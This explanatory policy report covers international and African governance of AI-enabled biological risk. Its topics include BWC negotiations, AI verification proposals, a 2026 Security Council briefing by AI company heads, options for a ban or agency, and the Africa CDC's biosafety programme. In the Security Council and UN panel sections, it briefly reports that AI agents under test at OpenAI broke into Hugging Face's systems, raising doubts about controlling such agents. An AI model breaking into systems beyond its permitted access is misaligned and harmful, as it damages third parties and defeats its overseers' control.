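A government could use this to prepare for AI, for example by asking for help training the officials who oversee university laboratories to judge projects that use biological AI models. The draft has no category for AI, but its listed aims include stronger national laws against misuse and making full use of scientific advances. The government would have to state the project's goals, length and cost. The draft encourages most recipients to pay 10% of the cost, and the poorest countries and small island states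 to pay 5%.

The fund would be voluntary, although India reminded delegates in August that discussions had begun with the idea of compulsory contributions. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, doubts that delegates have thought enough about where the money will come from. He argues that the mechanism will be a formality if donors only send existing aid through the fund.

The August session gave some support to his worry. The United States objected to letting donors other than BWC parties contribute, while every other delegation that spoke on the point in the main session wanted a wider pool. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to give money if the European Union could not. The fund could lose some of its most willing contributors because of this disagreement before it opens.

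### The draft text on verification

The draft would create another working group, open to all parties, to develop a verification system. The group would consider inspections and remote checks, compulsory declarations about laboratories, ways to investigate an alleged breach, and whether the BWC needs an organisation of its own. The draft suggests that the group meet for twenty days a year and report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032, unless the parties call a special conference sooner.

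The new group would study how scientific developments, including AI, affect verification. Such developments could make a proposed check less effective or make new kinds of check possible. For instance, the group might ask whether inspectors still learn much from counting large fermentation tanks when more of the preparatory work is done on computers.

The timetable is the obvious weakness, because decisions may have to wait until 2032 to take effect. In August, Meyer suggested that the parties find ways to put some of them into effect at the 2027 Review Conference. Delegates agreed on almost all the remaining points about what the new group would discuss, though the United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". India wanted any future system to treat all parties equally.

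### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was striking because the United States' refusal had ended the protocol talks. At the General Assembly's disarmament committee later that year, the United States invited other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI.

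As of March 2026, AI-based verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion within the BWC, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, another SIPRI publication (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). Neither SIPRI account describes what data the American system would use, who would run it, or what would happen when it raised an alarm.

The International Science Council, which brings together scientific unions and academies, published *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025). Zakaria and Naik suggest that AI could compare satellite images to find changes at a facility, and search scientific papers, patents and trade data for unusual patterns. Inspectors could use portable DNA sequencers, and AI could help them look for signs that an outbreak was not natural. Under the proposal, a designated BWC body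 would combine the findings with information that governments already report to the WHO and the Security Council.

Zakaria and Naik would use this information to place each country on a five-step scale, from "fully compliant" to "incomplete compliance". A state that failed to report because it had too few officials would get help, and nobody would treat its silence as proof of a weapons programme. States could appeal against their grade. A state that made no progress for more than five years despite help could face a deeper review and visits.

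They acknowledge that nobody can verify all biological research, and that monitoring only the highest-security laboratories would miss work spread across small ones with access to AI design tools. They also say that none of these remote measures could establish a violation, which would require an investigation.

Smith and colleagues are more sceptical and regard AI as an aid to human analysts, as in the nuclear field, where experts are exploring machine learning for safeguards work. Social media posts, early drafts of papers and collections of genetic data are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful and prohibited research often look the same. Satellite images can show a new building, but not what the scientists inside intend to do with their results.

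Suppose a system monitors 10,000 laboratories, one of which is secretly working on a weapon. Even if it always recognised the guilty laboratory and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one correct one. Somebody would have to visit all 101 laboratories or question the governments responsible for them. The BWC has no inspectors to do this and, as Smith and colleagues point out, no agreed procedure for assessing or contesting a finding made by AI. Better software would reduce false alarms, but governments would still need to agree on who investigates the remaining alarms.

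A more modest use for AI is to help parties prepare their yearly confidence-building reports. Smith and colleagues cite figures from the Implementation Support Unit showing that 136 of 189 parties had submitted at least one report since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year and 35 had never submitted one. They attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. An AI tool could extract information from old scanned forms, draft the new report and warn officials when this year's list of laboratories did not match last year's. An official would check the report before sending it. This would probably do more for openness in the next few years than an ambitious detection system, although it would not expose a government that lied consistently.

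### How close the parties are to agreement

The Working Group has agreed on nearly all of its draft, some of it only informally. Delegates mark passages green once they agree on them in a formal session and yellow once they agree informally. About half of the draft was green in December 2025. The Implementation Support Unit calculated that 93.5% was green or yellow by the end of the August 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer put the figure at 98.2% with bracketed text included, but brackets mark wording that delegations still dispute. He said the last steps are the problem, as they are when climbing in the Himalayas.

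The percentages make agreement look closer than it is, because they measure the amount of text, and a single disputed word can hold up a whole mechanism. Every green passage is also provisional, since delegations can withdraw their agreement if they do not accept the complete report. On the first day in August, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what the point was of sending people to those talks, and adjourned early.

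He also postponed the most divisive subjects: the role of the annual meeting, whether the new bodies must take every decision by consensus, and the long dispute over trade restrictions. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals because the same equipment may be essential for making vaccines. Smith and colleagues note that export controls cover more and more software and technology, so a government that restricted the export of a biological AI model could set off the same dispute.

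India and Norway led small-group talks on the subject. India reported a provisional understanding among countries including the United States, France and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran and China on the other. That understanding began to break down when the main session discussed it. Cuba wanted to replace "challenges" to cooperation with "obstacles" in the compromise text. The United States wanted to let a new advisory group choose whether to report on cooperation, while Iran wanted to make the report compulsory. Delegates did agree on a paragraph about limits to transfers, after the facilitators rewrote it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted.

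The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress in August, especially on the science mechanism, but questions whether it was enough for the group to finish on time. UNODA lists the group's final session for 7–11 December 2026 in Geneva, so its outcome was not yet known as of 4 December. The annual meeting on 14–16 December will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

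### What would happen if the talks failed

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in his farewell speech in August that the whole process "risks imploding". He said that if the parties failed to agree, they would be back where they were in 2021, before they had decided to discuss verification again. Guthrie thinks many governments would then refuse to pay for another four years of meetings.

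CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another treaty would serve better. The obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Its parties could discuss how to investigate an alleged attack and could seek scientific advice on doing so. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so they would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism and would avoid much of the quarrel over trade.

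That convenience is also the main reason to doubt the idea. Countries that value Article X would lose their best bargaining position and might see little point in taking part. The Protocol also covers only the use of weapons, whereas the BWC bans developing and producing them as well. A government that used AI to design a weapon and stored the result would violate the BWC but not the Protocol. Moving the discussion to the Protocol might improve investigations after an attack but do little to stop preparations for one.

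Bencini expects agreement. The 2022 conference reached consensus in unfavourable conditions, and he now sees the outline of a deal on the two mechanisms. Guthrie observes that delegations often save their final concessions until the deadline is close, but that other negotiations have failed because too much was left for the last days. Positions can change quickly, as a small example from the August session shows. At lunchtime on the final day, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a paragraph on confidence-building reports, and by the end of the afternoon everyone had accepted it.

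Most delegations broadly support the draft. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two that have objected in recent sessions, but the United States also resisted several proposals in August, including a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China supports. A deal therefore depends on governments that have serious disputes with one another over other issues.

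If member states reach an agreement and the Review Conference approves it, experts could begin studying AI models within a year or so. They would advise governments, but a government that did not want to regulate its AI companies could ignore the advice.

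## The case for new international rules on AI

Supporters of new international rules want governments to have a clear duty to regulate AI companies, rather than advice they can ignore. They argue that the people who wrote the older treaties had weapons and diseases in mind, not AI developers. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model that gives someone real help with a dangerous experiment. That person has probably committed a crime, but it is much less clear that the company broke the law, or that its government had to make it test the model before release. Supporters would write that duty into an international text, and many also want a UN body to check that governments carry it out.

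### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

The head of a large AI company put part of this case to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting on AI during the General Assembly's week of world leaders. France convened the meeting as the Council's president for that month. The Council's formal meetings on AI date back to July 2023, when the United Kingdom called the first (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the French meeting as the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

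Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council by video that the two main dangers were people misusing AI, for example for bioterrorism, and developers losing control of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that he considered both serious enough to concern the Council, not only economic or technology ministries. He advised governments to start with "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models and for evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also mentions a request that serious safety incidents be reported internationally.

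The ban would change little for Anthropic, since the company says it already tests every model for dangerous biological capabilities. Common testing standards would matter more, because they would also apply to competitors that test less.

Among the other speakers, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license the most advanced systems. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, instead defended open-source models and said the biggest risk was a few companies and countries holding all the power. His company had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Similarly, in biology, a safeguard that stops a terrorist may also stop a vaccine researcher.

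### How the Council's members answered

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council disagreed about who should regulate AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers all five.

- France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI.
- The United Kingdom also wanted global standards, but planned to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027.
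- The United States rejected any "global regulatory scheme" and wanted the Council to concentrate on sharing good practice.
- China called for closer cooperation on regulation and emergencies. Its ambassador also warned against exclusive technology blocs, according to People Matters' *Tech leaders to UN*.
- Russia said that each state should decide its own controls on AI, and that international talks should take place between governments and proceed by consensus.

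These answers, as news agencies reported them, dealt more with AI regulation in general than with Amodei's proposed ban. A narrow ban might be easier for the sceptics to accept than a regulator. Russia's position, for example, leaves room for a common prohibition that each country enforces through its own laws. The United States had promised a year earlier to lead an effort to enforce the BWC. But neither government has said it would vote for such a ban.

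allAfrica's *Liberia Advances A3/A3+ Strategy* lists Liberia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia as the Council's African members in 2026. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, urged governments that week not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe. African members had said more about their priorities in the Council's debate of September 2025. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", while Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the Council to make sure that humans supervise military AI. An agreement that offered these countries only a prohibition would leave out much of what they asked for.

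### What a ban would add to the BWC

A ban only on using AI to make biological weapons would add very little, because the BWC and Resolution 1540 already cover such weapons however they are made. It could still extend the prohibition to the few states outside the BWC and make clear that it covers work done on a computer. It would also give governments an easy first agreement, which seems to be a large part of its appeal.

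A ban could do more if it regulated the models as well as their users. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the BWC. The Dialogues, which produced a further statement in London in April 2026, are one of the few places where leading researchers from China and the West sign the same text on AI.

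If a company releases a powerful model without testing it, and the model turns out to give substantial help in making a weapon, the company has broken the rule under the Beijing wording, whatever it intended. Under a ban on use, it has done nothing wrong unless it wanted to help make a weapon. The Beijing wording would therefore give governments a reason to require tests before release.

But somebody would have to decide how much help is "substantial", since even a biology textbook helps a beginner. Publishing the test questions could also be dangerous, because a list of what a model must not explain could guide someone who wants to cause harm. University groups that publish small biological models may have neither the money nor the security clearance for the tests that a large company can run, so a workable ban would probably need different duties for different developers.

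### Four ways to adopt it

Governments could put a ban into four kinds of text, and the faster ones have obvious drawbacks.

| Form | Whom it would bind | How soon it could come | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution modelled on 1540 | All UN members | Months, if no permanent member objects | Any of the five can veto it |
| General Assembly declaration | Nobody | Months to a few years | Governments can ignore it |
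| Protocol to the BWC | BWC parties that ratify it | Several years | The parties negotiate by consensus |
| New treaty | States that join it | Several years or longer | Countries with large AI companies may stay out |

The Security Council has moved quickly on a similar subject before. President George W. Bush asked for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in September 2003, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 the following April. A resolution on AI could oblige every government to make it a crime to use AI for biological weapons, and to require developers of the most capable models to test them. States would report on their laws to a committee, as they do under Resolution 1540.

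To create binding duties of this kind, the Security Council would normally first find a threat to international peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the role of AI in such findings as underdeveloped. The Council made this finding for Resolution 1540 without waiting for a particular attack, so it could do the same for AI. Some governments complained in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for everyone else, and they would have more reason to complain if a resolution on AI also shaped their technology industries.

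A General Assembly declaration would give every country a vote and be easier to pass, though even popular proposals can stall there. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, a practice almost no government defended. But some countries also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, while others wanted to allow it. In 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, and 34 states voted against it. A ban on AI-made biological weapons could stall in the same way if some countries insisted on adding military AI, open-source models or promises to share technology.

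A protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would keep the new rules within a treaty whose parties already share definitions and a meeting schedule, but their last attempt to negotiate one failed in 2001. A separate treaty could avoid the BWC's consensus rule, because the UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty text by majority vote. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked agreement at a conference. However, countries can still refuse to join a treaty adopted this way. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers.

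The most realistic approach may be to adopt a political declaration now and a binding text later. The declaration could set out what governments should start requiring of their companies, and negotiators would then learn from experience which of those national rules work.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can make rules. Earlier international efforts, including summits in Britain, South Korea and France, led only to voluntary pledges.

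The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss the findings and compare national policies. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, places the Dialogue's launch among a series of UN meetings in late September 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. It limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so a government's secret weapons programme falls outside their remit.

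People often compare the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Climate scientists work largely from public measurements, whereas AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models, and the UN panel cannot make them hand over their test results. The IPCC's history suggests that governments can accept a scientific finding and still argue for decades about who should act on it.

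In September 2026 the panel considered the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that it offered no assurance that people can reliably control such software agents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel also called for stronger safeguards. The finding about control concerns software agents and has little bearing on biology.

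The UN Security Council has heard about biological risks mainly from individual speakers. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the Council's September 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio warns that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. He spoke as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a separate review written by more than 100 experts and backed by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN.

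The panel could help biosecurity by regularly estimating uplift. Governments now rely heavily on companies' own tests, which rivals and foreign governments have reason to distrust. An estimate from scientists appointed by the whole General Assembly would be harder to dismiss, and the BWC's proposed science mechanism could use it without repeating the work.

### Proposals for a new agency

Some supporters want an institution that can check what developers do. On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common minimum standards for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks. He pointed out that people trust aviation, medicine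 and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account.

Proposals for an international AI agency are usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. A similar agency for AI could inspect the large data centres where companies train general-purpose models and confirm that the companies had carried out the required tests. It could also help poorer countries with peaceful uses of AI in return for accepting the rules, much as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming.

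Uranium and plutonium are easier to monitor than AI models because they are scarce and can be weighed. Anyone can copy a trained model in minutes, and many biological models need far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so an agency that watched only the largest data centres could miss them. Even with nuclear material, the IAEA had trouble detecting secret work. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared.

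The politics also differ. The five recognised nuclear powers never had to accept the same inspections as other countries. An AI agency that made a similar exception for the most advanced countries would leave out the companies it most needed to inspect.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a different design, based partly on aviation regulation. An international organisation would certify countries, and each government would supervise its own companies. Participating countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Governments would then have a commercial reason to regulate, and foreign inspectors would not need to enter private companies. The import ban would work only if the large markets joined, and it would do little about biological AI models that can be downloaded for free.

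In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN expert body appointed by Guterres considered an AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. It suggested that governments might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. Supporters of an agency can argue that the incidents of 2026 have met that condition for AI agents, but the case is weaker for biology, where the evidence of uplift is still disputed.

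### Duplication, delay and the veto

Critics object that the world already has the Biological Weapons Convention, a Security Council resolution on non-state actors and at least two international scientific reviews of AI. Each new body needs money and meetings, and a small country may have one diplomat covering all of them. Supporters reply that no existing body is responsible for checking AI models. They could reduce the overlap by using the convention's definition of a biological weapon and limiting the new agreement to the duties that concern AI developers.

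The Council has also spread its attention widely. States raised such varied issues in its September 2025 debate that Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* concludes the Council needs a narrower focus if it continues to work on AI. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would at least give the Council a narrower focus.

Delay is a harder problem. Companies release new models every few months, but in November 2026 Guterres was still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons that he had hoped they would finish that year. Negotiators could keep a new agreement up to date after adoption by putting only the basic duties in the main text and letting a technical committee revise the tests, but this would not speed up the negotiations.

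Any permanent member could veto a binding Security Council resolution, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation sees no consensus among the five even for a new Council committee or agenda item on AI. It recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert groups. It also argues that repeated debates can gradually normalize certain ideas until governments are ready to write them into a treaty. That may happen, but the debates offer little protection in the meantime.

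Even after a unanimous vote, many countries would have to write the necessary national laws from scratch. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed for AI.

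## The case for leadership by regional bodies such as the Africa CDC

Supporters of regional leadership think the African Union is better placed than the Security Council to help the other 45 members write those laws. They say regional bodies know their members' laboratories and legal systems, and that 55 governments can agree on common rules sooner than nearly 200. They also want African states to help write rules that other countries would otherwise write for them. *Artificial intelligence for health security in Africa*, by Standley, Breugelmans and colleagues, argues that African institutions have had too small a part in the global debate on AI risks. It cites a set of principles for the responsible use of AI in biological design, which scientists published in March 2024. Almost a year later, the principles had no signatories based in Africa and only a few registered supporters there.

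Few supporters of regional leadership want to do without global rules. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu call global AI governance necessary but insufficient, because AI's harms occur in particular places and local institutions have to deal with them. They note that eight of the 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI are African. That is a fifth of the panel, while African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's members.

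Regional priorities can also differ from global ones. Daily Maverick's *Beyond infrastructure* describes how armed groups in 2023 seized Sudan's National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum, which held samples of polio, measles and cholera. A treaty on AI models would not have helped the laboratory's staff. A regional agency can treat guards, freezers and inventories as urgent while also working on AI.

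### The Africa CDC's biosafety and biosecurity initiative

The Africa CDC cannot give orders to governments, so it has tried to influence them by preparing resources they can use. It launched its Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative in 2019 and spent the following year asking member states what they lacked. WHO-coordinated reviews had found that nearly three-quarters of African countries had little or no capacity in biosafety and biosecurity.

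The best argument for working through a regional body is probably that it can help countries meet several sets of international duties together. The initiative aims to do this for the International Health Regulations, the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540, which a health agency, a small support unit and a Security Council committee handle separately at the global level. A ministry with two biosafety officers cannot run three programmes, and many measures, such as controlling who enters a laboratory, count towards all three sets of duties.

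Five regional working groups do much of the coordination, one each for Central, East, North, Southern and West Africa. Governments nominate the members, who come from human and animal health, customs, the security services, parliaments and universities. They comment on draft standards and laws before these go to the African Union, so customs officers, for example, review the sample transport rules they would have to apply.

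The initiative also trains people through a certification programme that began in 2022. The programme has three levels and four specialisms: managing biological risks, handling biological waste, running high-containment facilities, and maintaining biological safety cabinets. These ventilated cabinets keep germs away from the person working at them only if somebody tests and repairs them regularly, and many countries had nobody qualified to do so.

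Institutions can also earn certificates. Trained assessors visit a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, go through a standard checklist and recommend a rating from zero to five stars. The rating affects which kinds of work the laboratory may do. A poorly equipped laboratory can earn one or two stars and then improve, whereas a pass-or-fail rating would give it little reason to try.

### From a continental framework to national law

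The most ambitious part of the initiative is a legal framework that states can copy into their own law, a process the African Union calls domestication. Under the draft, a government would name a lead agency, set national standards, assess biological risks and regulate laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents. It would also arrange training for laboratory staff and control how the laboratories transfer, store and destroy the agents.

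Officials and lawyers first map a country's laws by listing the acts and regulations that already apply, comparing them with the framework and noting what is missing. They then write a plan for filling the gaps, after which drafters prepare a bill and parliament votes on it. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM) is the Africa CDC's main partner in the initiative. Its *Eswatini launches legal mapping and domestication planning process for biosafety and biosecurity* describes a five-day meeting to produce the map and the plan. ASLM's director of programmes, Talkmore Maruta, warned participants that they would need to keep lobbying for political support and money after the meeting.

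Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone went first, and *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework* (Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from their experience. Its authors include senior staff of ASLM and the Africa CDC who ran the programme, so the study is not an independent test of it. Burkina Faso came next, and in April 2025 Zimbabwe became the sixth country to start, according to ASLM's *Zimbabwe Joins Continental Effort to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity Legal Frameworks* (2025).

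*Africa CDC Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative*, a July 2025 presentation (Masuku, 2025), listed domestication as "done" in seven countries. But Africa CDC's own review, *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, says only that seven countries had written roadmaps and trained legal drafters. It describes early domestication in countries such as Zimbabwe and Botswana, slowed by political and institutional obstacles. The review's account is easier to believe because Masuku's presentation also concluded that legal adoption had lagged behind the rest of the initiative.

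The framework's history only partly supports the claim that regions move faster. Heads of state had adopted the text by the middle of 2025, about six years after the initiative was launched. The WHO's members negotiated the main text of the Pandemic Agreement in about three and a half years, even though its subject was more contentious. But Zambia could map its laws in 2022, when the African framework was still a draft, and no country had to wait for sixty others to ratify it. The regional approach seems to help more by letting willing countries start early than by producing agreement quickly.

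### What the initiative achieved by 2025

The Africa CDC's evaluation covers the initiative's first five-year strategy, for 2021 to 2025. Between April and June 2025, the evaluators collected the views of 297 people from 53 of the 55 member states through 199 survey responses, 71 interviews and seven focus groups. They also reviewed documents and judged the results against 69 indicators.

| Area | Result by mid-2025 | Shortfall |
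|---|---|---|
| Africa CDC staff | A dedicated unit | 40% of the planned staff |
| Regional working groups | All five running, with 100 meetings held | Uneven participation |
| Legal framework | Adopted by heads of state; laws mapped in eight countries | Slow progress into national law |
| Certified institutions | Four, with 45 trained assessors | Slower than planned |
| Certified professionals | 315 at the first level; 45 had begun the second | Weak mentoring and few links to national posts |
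| National institutes and laboratories | Targeted support | Uneven upgrades, mostly with outside money |

The 315 professionals amount to an average of fewer than six per member state. The programme had trained more than ten assessors for every laboratory it certified, so a shortage of assessors is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle to certification. The evaluators blame technical and operational difficulties, and they also found that many laboratories lacked equipment.

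Most of these figures count activities, such as attendance at courses and meetings. They don't measure how many accidents or thefts the initiative prevented, which would be very hard to measure anywhere. Many of the survey respondents had helped to run the programme or taken its courses, so they had some reason to judge it favourably, but they still reported weaknesses. In the presentation, Masuku calls sustainability the largest unresolved problem, especially in countries with no national strategy or budget for biosafety and biosecurity.

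Africa CDC's Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative depends heavily on foreign donors. ASLM's *Africa Charts New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Tackle Cross-Border Threats* (2025) names Canada's Weapons Threat Reduction Program, the World Bank, two American government agencies and the Nuclear Threat Initiative among its backers. Under the *Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative 2021-2025 Strategic Plan*, donors can choose activities that fit their mandates and carry them out directly with countries, while Africa CDC coordinates. This brings in money, but it weakens the argument that regional leadership lets Africans set the priorities. A donor with a mandate to stop the spread of weapons may pay to secure a collection of pathogens but have no budget for a ministry's routine biosafety inspections.

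### The new strategy and AI

The Africa CDC consulted member states region by region before writing its next strategy. At a meeting in Tunis, officials from Algeria, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco and Tunisia agreed on priorities for North Africa (ASLM, *Africa CDC concludes North Africa Regional Consultative Meeting*). The evaluators had recommended that the new strategy address the risks of new technology.

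The Africa CDC launched the strategy for 2026 to 2030 at a global health security conference in Kuala Lumpur. Ngailo (2026), in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security*, lists its seven priorities:

- governance and coordination
- workforce development
- laboratory systems
- legal and regulatory frameworks
- partnerships
- innovation
- sustainable financing

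The strategy mainly aims to make the existing programme last by moving more of the work and cost to national governments. Between 2022 and the launch, the programme trained and certified more than 650 people. AI is not a separate priority in the strategy. Ngailo's account for ASLM mentions it once, in a sentence on "emerging challenges such as cyber-biosecurity, artificial intelligence, and advances in biotechnology".

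Masisi, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, looked for practical provisions on AI in the new strategy and in the rules of other African bodies. They found that the Africa CDC's certification courses cover only laboratory safety and physical containment. No course teaches officials to check an AI design tool or screen genetic sequences for possible misuse.

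Masisi and colleagues reviewed biosafety laws and review procedures in several African countries and found none that explicitly requires scientists to disclose their use of AI in designing an experiment. Suppose a university team plans to have an AI model suggest changes to a viral protein. A certified biosafety officer reviewing the project would know how to check the safety cabinets, staff training and waste plans. But she would probably not learn from the application form which model the team used, what else the model had produced, or who could download the results.

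National laws have the same gap. South Africa's law on genetically modified organisms covers producing, using and releasing them, but has no procedure for assessing a sequence that exists only on a computer. Ethiopia's law likewise starts to apply at the import, use or release of an organism. Nigeria went further in 2019 by extending its biosafety agency's authority to gene editing and synthetic biology, but its 2024 national AI strategy has no provisions on biological AI models that people could misuse.

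Masisi and colleagues think Africa can fix this without a large new institution, by adding questions about AI to existing biosafety reviews, training key staff, and setting basic expectations for synthesis screening. The Africa CDC could do much of this through its current network, for example by adding a module on AI to the second level of certification. It would first have to find teachers, since few people can judge both a laboratory experiment and the computer model behind it.

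### The Addis Ababa proposals of 2024

Two workshops in Addis Ababa in 2024 produced more specific ideas. The Africa CDC, the WHO and Germany's public health institute organised the first, in March, as part of a joint programme on disease surveillance. Members of a panel on AI there worked with other participants to develop the panel's discussion into the paper by Standley and colleagues, published in November 2025.

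The paper is mostly about the benefits of AI. The Africa CDC already uses machine learning to search public reports for signs of outbreaks, and the paper says AI could also speed up vaccine design and help health ministries decide where to send supplies. It says it is debatable whether information from chatbots leads to real danger, and that specialised tools that could help someone modify a pathogen are a greater concern. To prevent misuse, it proposes relying mainly on synthesis screening and on rules for buying equipment and materials, and it also calls for developers to evaluate models before release.

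One recommendation is that governments use plans that already exist. Many African countries have written national action plans for health security after outside reviews of their compliance with the International Health Regulations. A ministry could use the next revision of its plan to decide where AI would help and what oversight it needs.

One of the paper's eighteen authors worked at the Africa CDC, and nine worked at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an Oslo-based international organisation that funds vaccine research. The authors say they speak for themselves, so their proposals are evidence of what specialists in contact with the Africa CDC think. The Africa CDC has not adopted the proposals as policy.

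The second workshop, in September 2024, brought together more than fifty established and younger specialists. The Brown University Pandemic Center, one of the organisers, reported that participants wanted the African Union to set up a committee on AI in vaccine development. The committee would establish a regulatory framework within six months to maximise the benefits of AI in vaccine design and reduce the risks. Participants also suggested looking for gaps in the rules on AI, biosafety and biosecurity, and running exercises in which officials from the African Union or local governments would practise dealing with AI's risks and benefits.

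Six months was very optimistic for an organisation that had spent years on a legal framework for laboratories. The proposed committee would also have covered only vaccine design, although people can use the same models for other purposes. Two years later, Masisi and colleagues still found few structured arrangements in Africa for monitoring AI tools that could be misused.

A fellowship launched at the same workshop has made more progress. Its 2026 group has 36 members from more than 15 countries, according to Daily Maverick, and each year five to seven people start year-long placements at organisations such as the Africa CDC and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. A fellow who has worked in Geneva and then returns to a health ministry may do more to connect the two systems than another joint statement would. An American foundation pays for the current programme.

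### Who handles AI in the African Union

Ministers responsible for communications and digital technology endorsed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy in June 2024, and the Union published it the following month. The Union's health agency, the Africa CDC, did not write it. The strategy encourages governments to use AI for development and to identify and reduce risks in ways that suit African conditions. Standley and colleagues found that it makes broad recommendations on AI in health but gives little detail on opportunities or obstacles. They suggest using its implementation to better align policies on data, health and biosecurity.

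The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has a separate AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030. It proposes a continental standard for certifying AI, but Masisi and colleagues found no biosecurity guidelines in it for screening sequences. The new health strategy lists AI as a challenge, and the AI strategy covers health in general terms, but neither appears to make anyone responsible for checking what AI models can do in biology.

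Senior staff of the Africa CDC have taken an interest in AI. *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response* (Ndembi, Rammer et al., 2025), co-written by the agency's Director-General, Jean Kaseya, calls for an ethical framework and guidelines. Like the WHO's guidance on AI in health care, these could not replace biosecurity rules.

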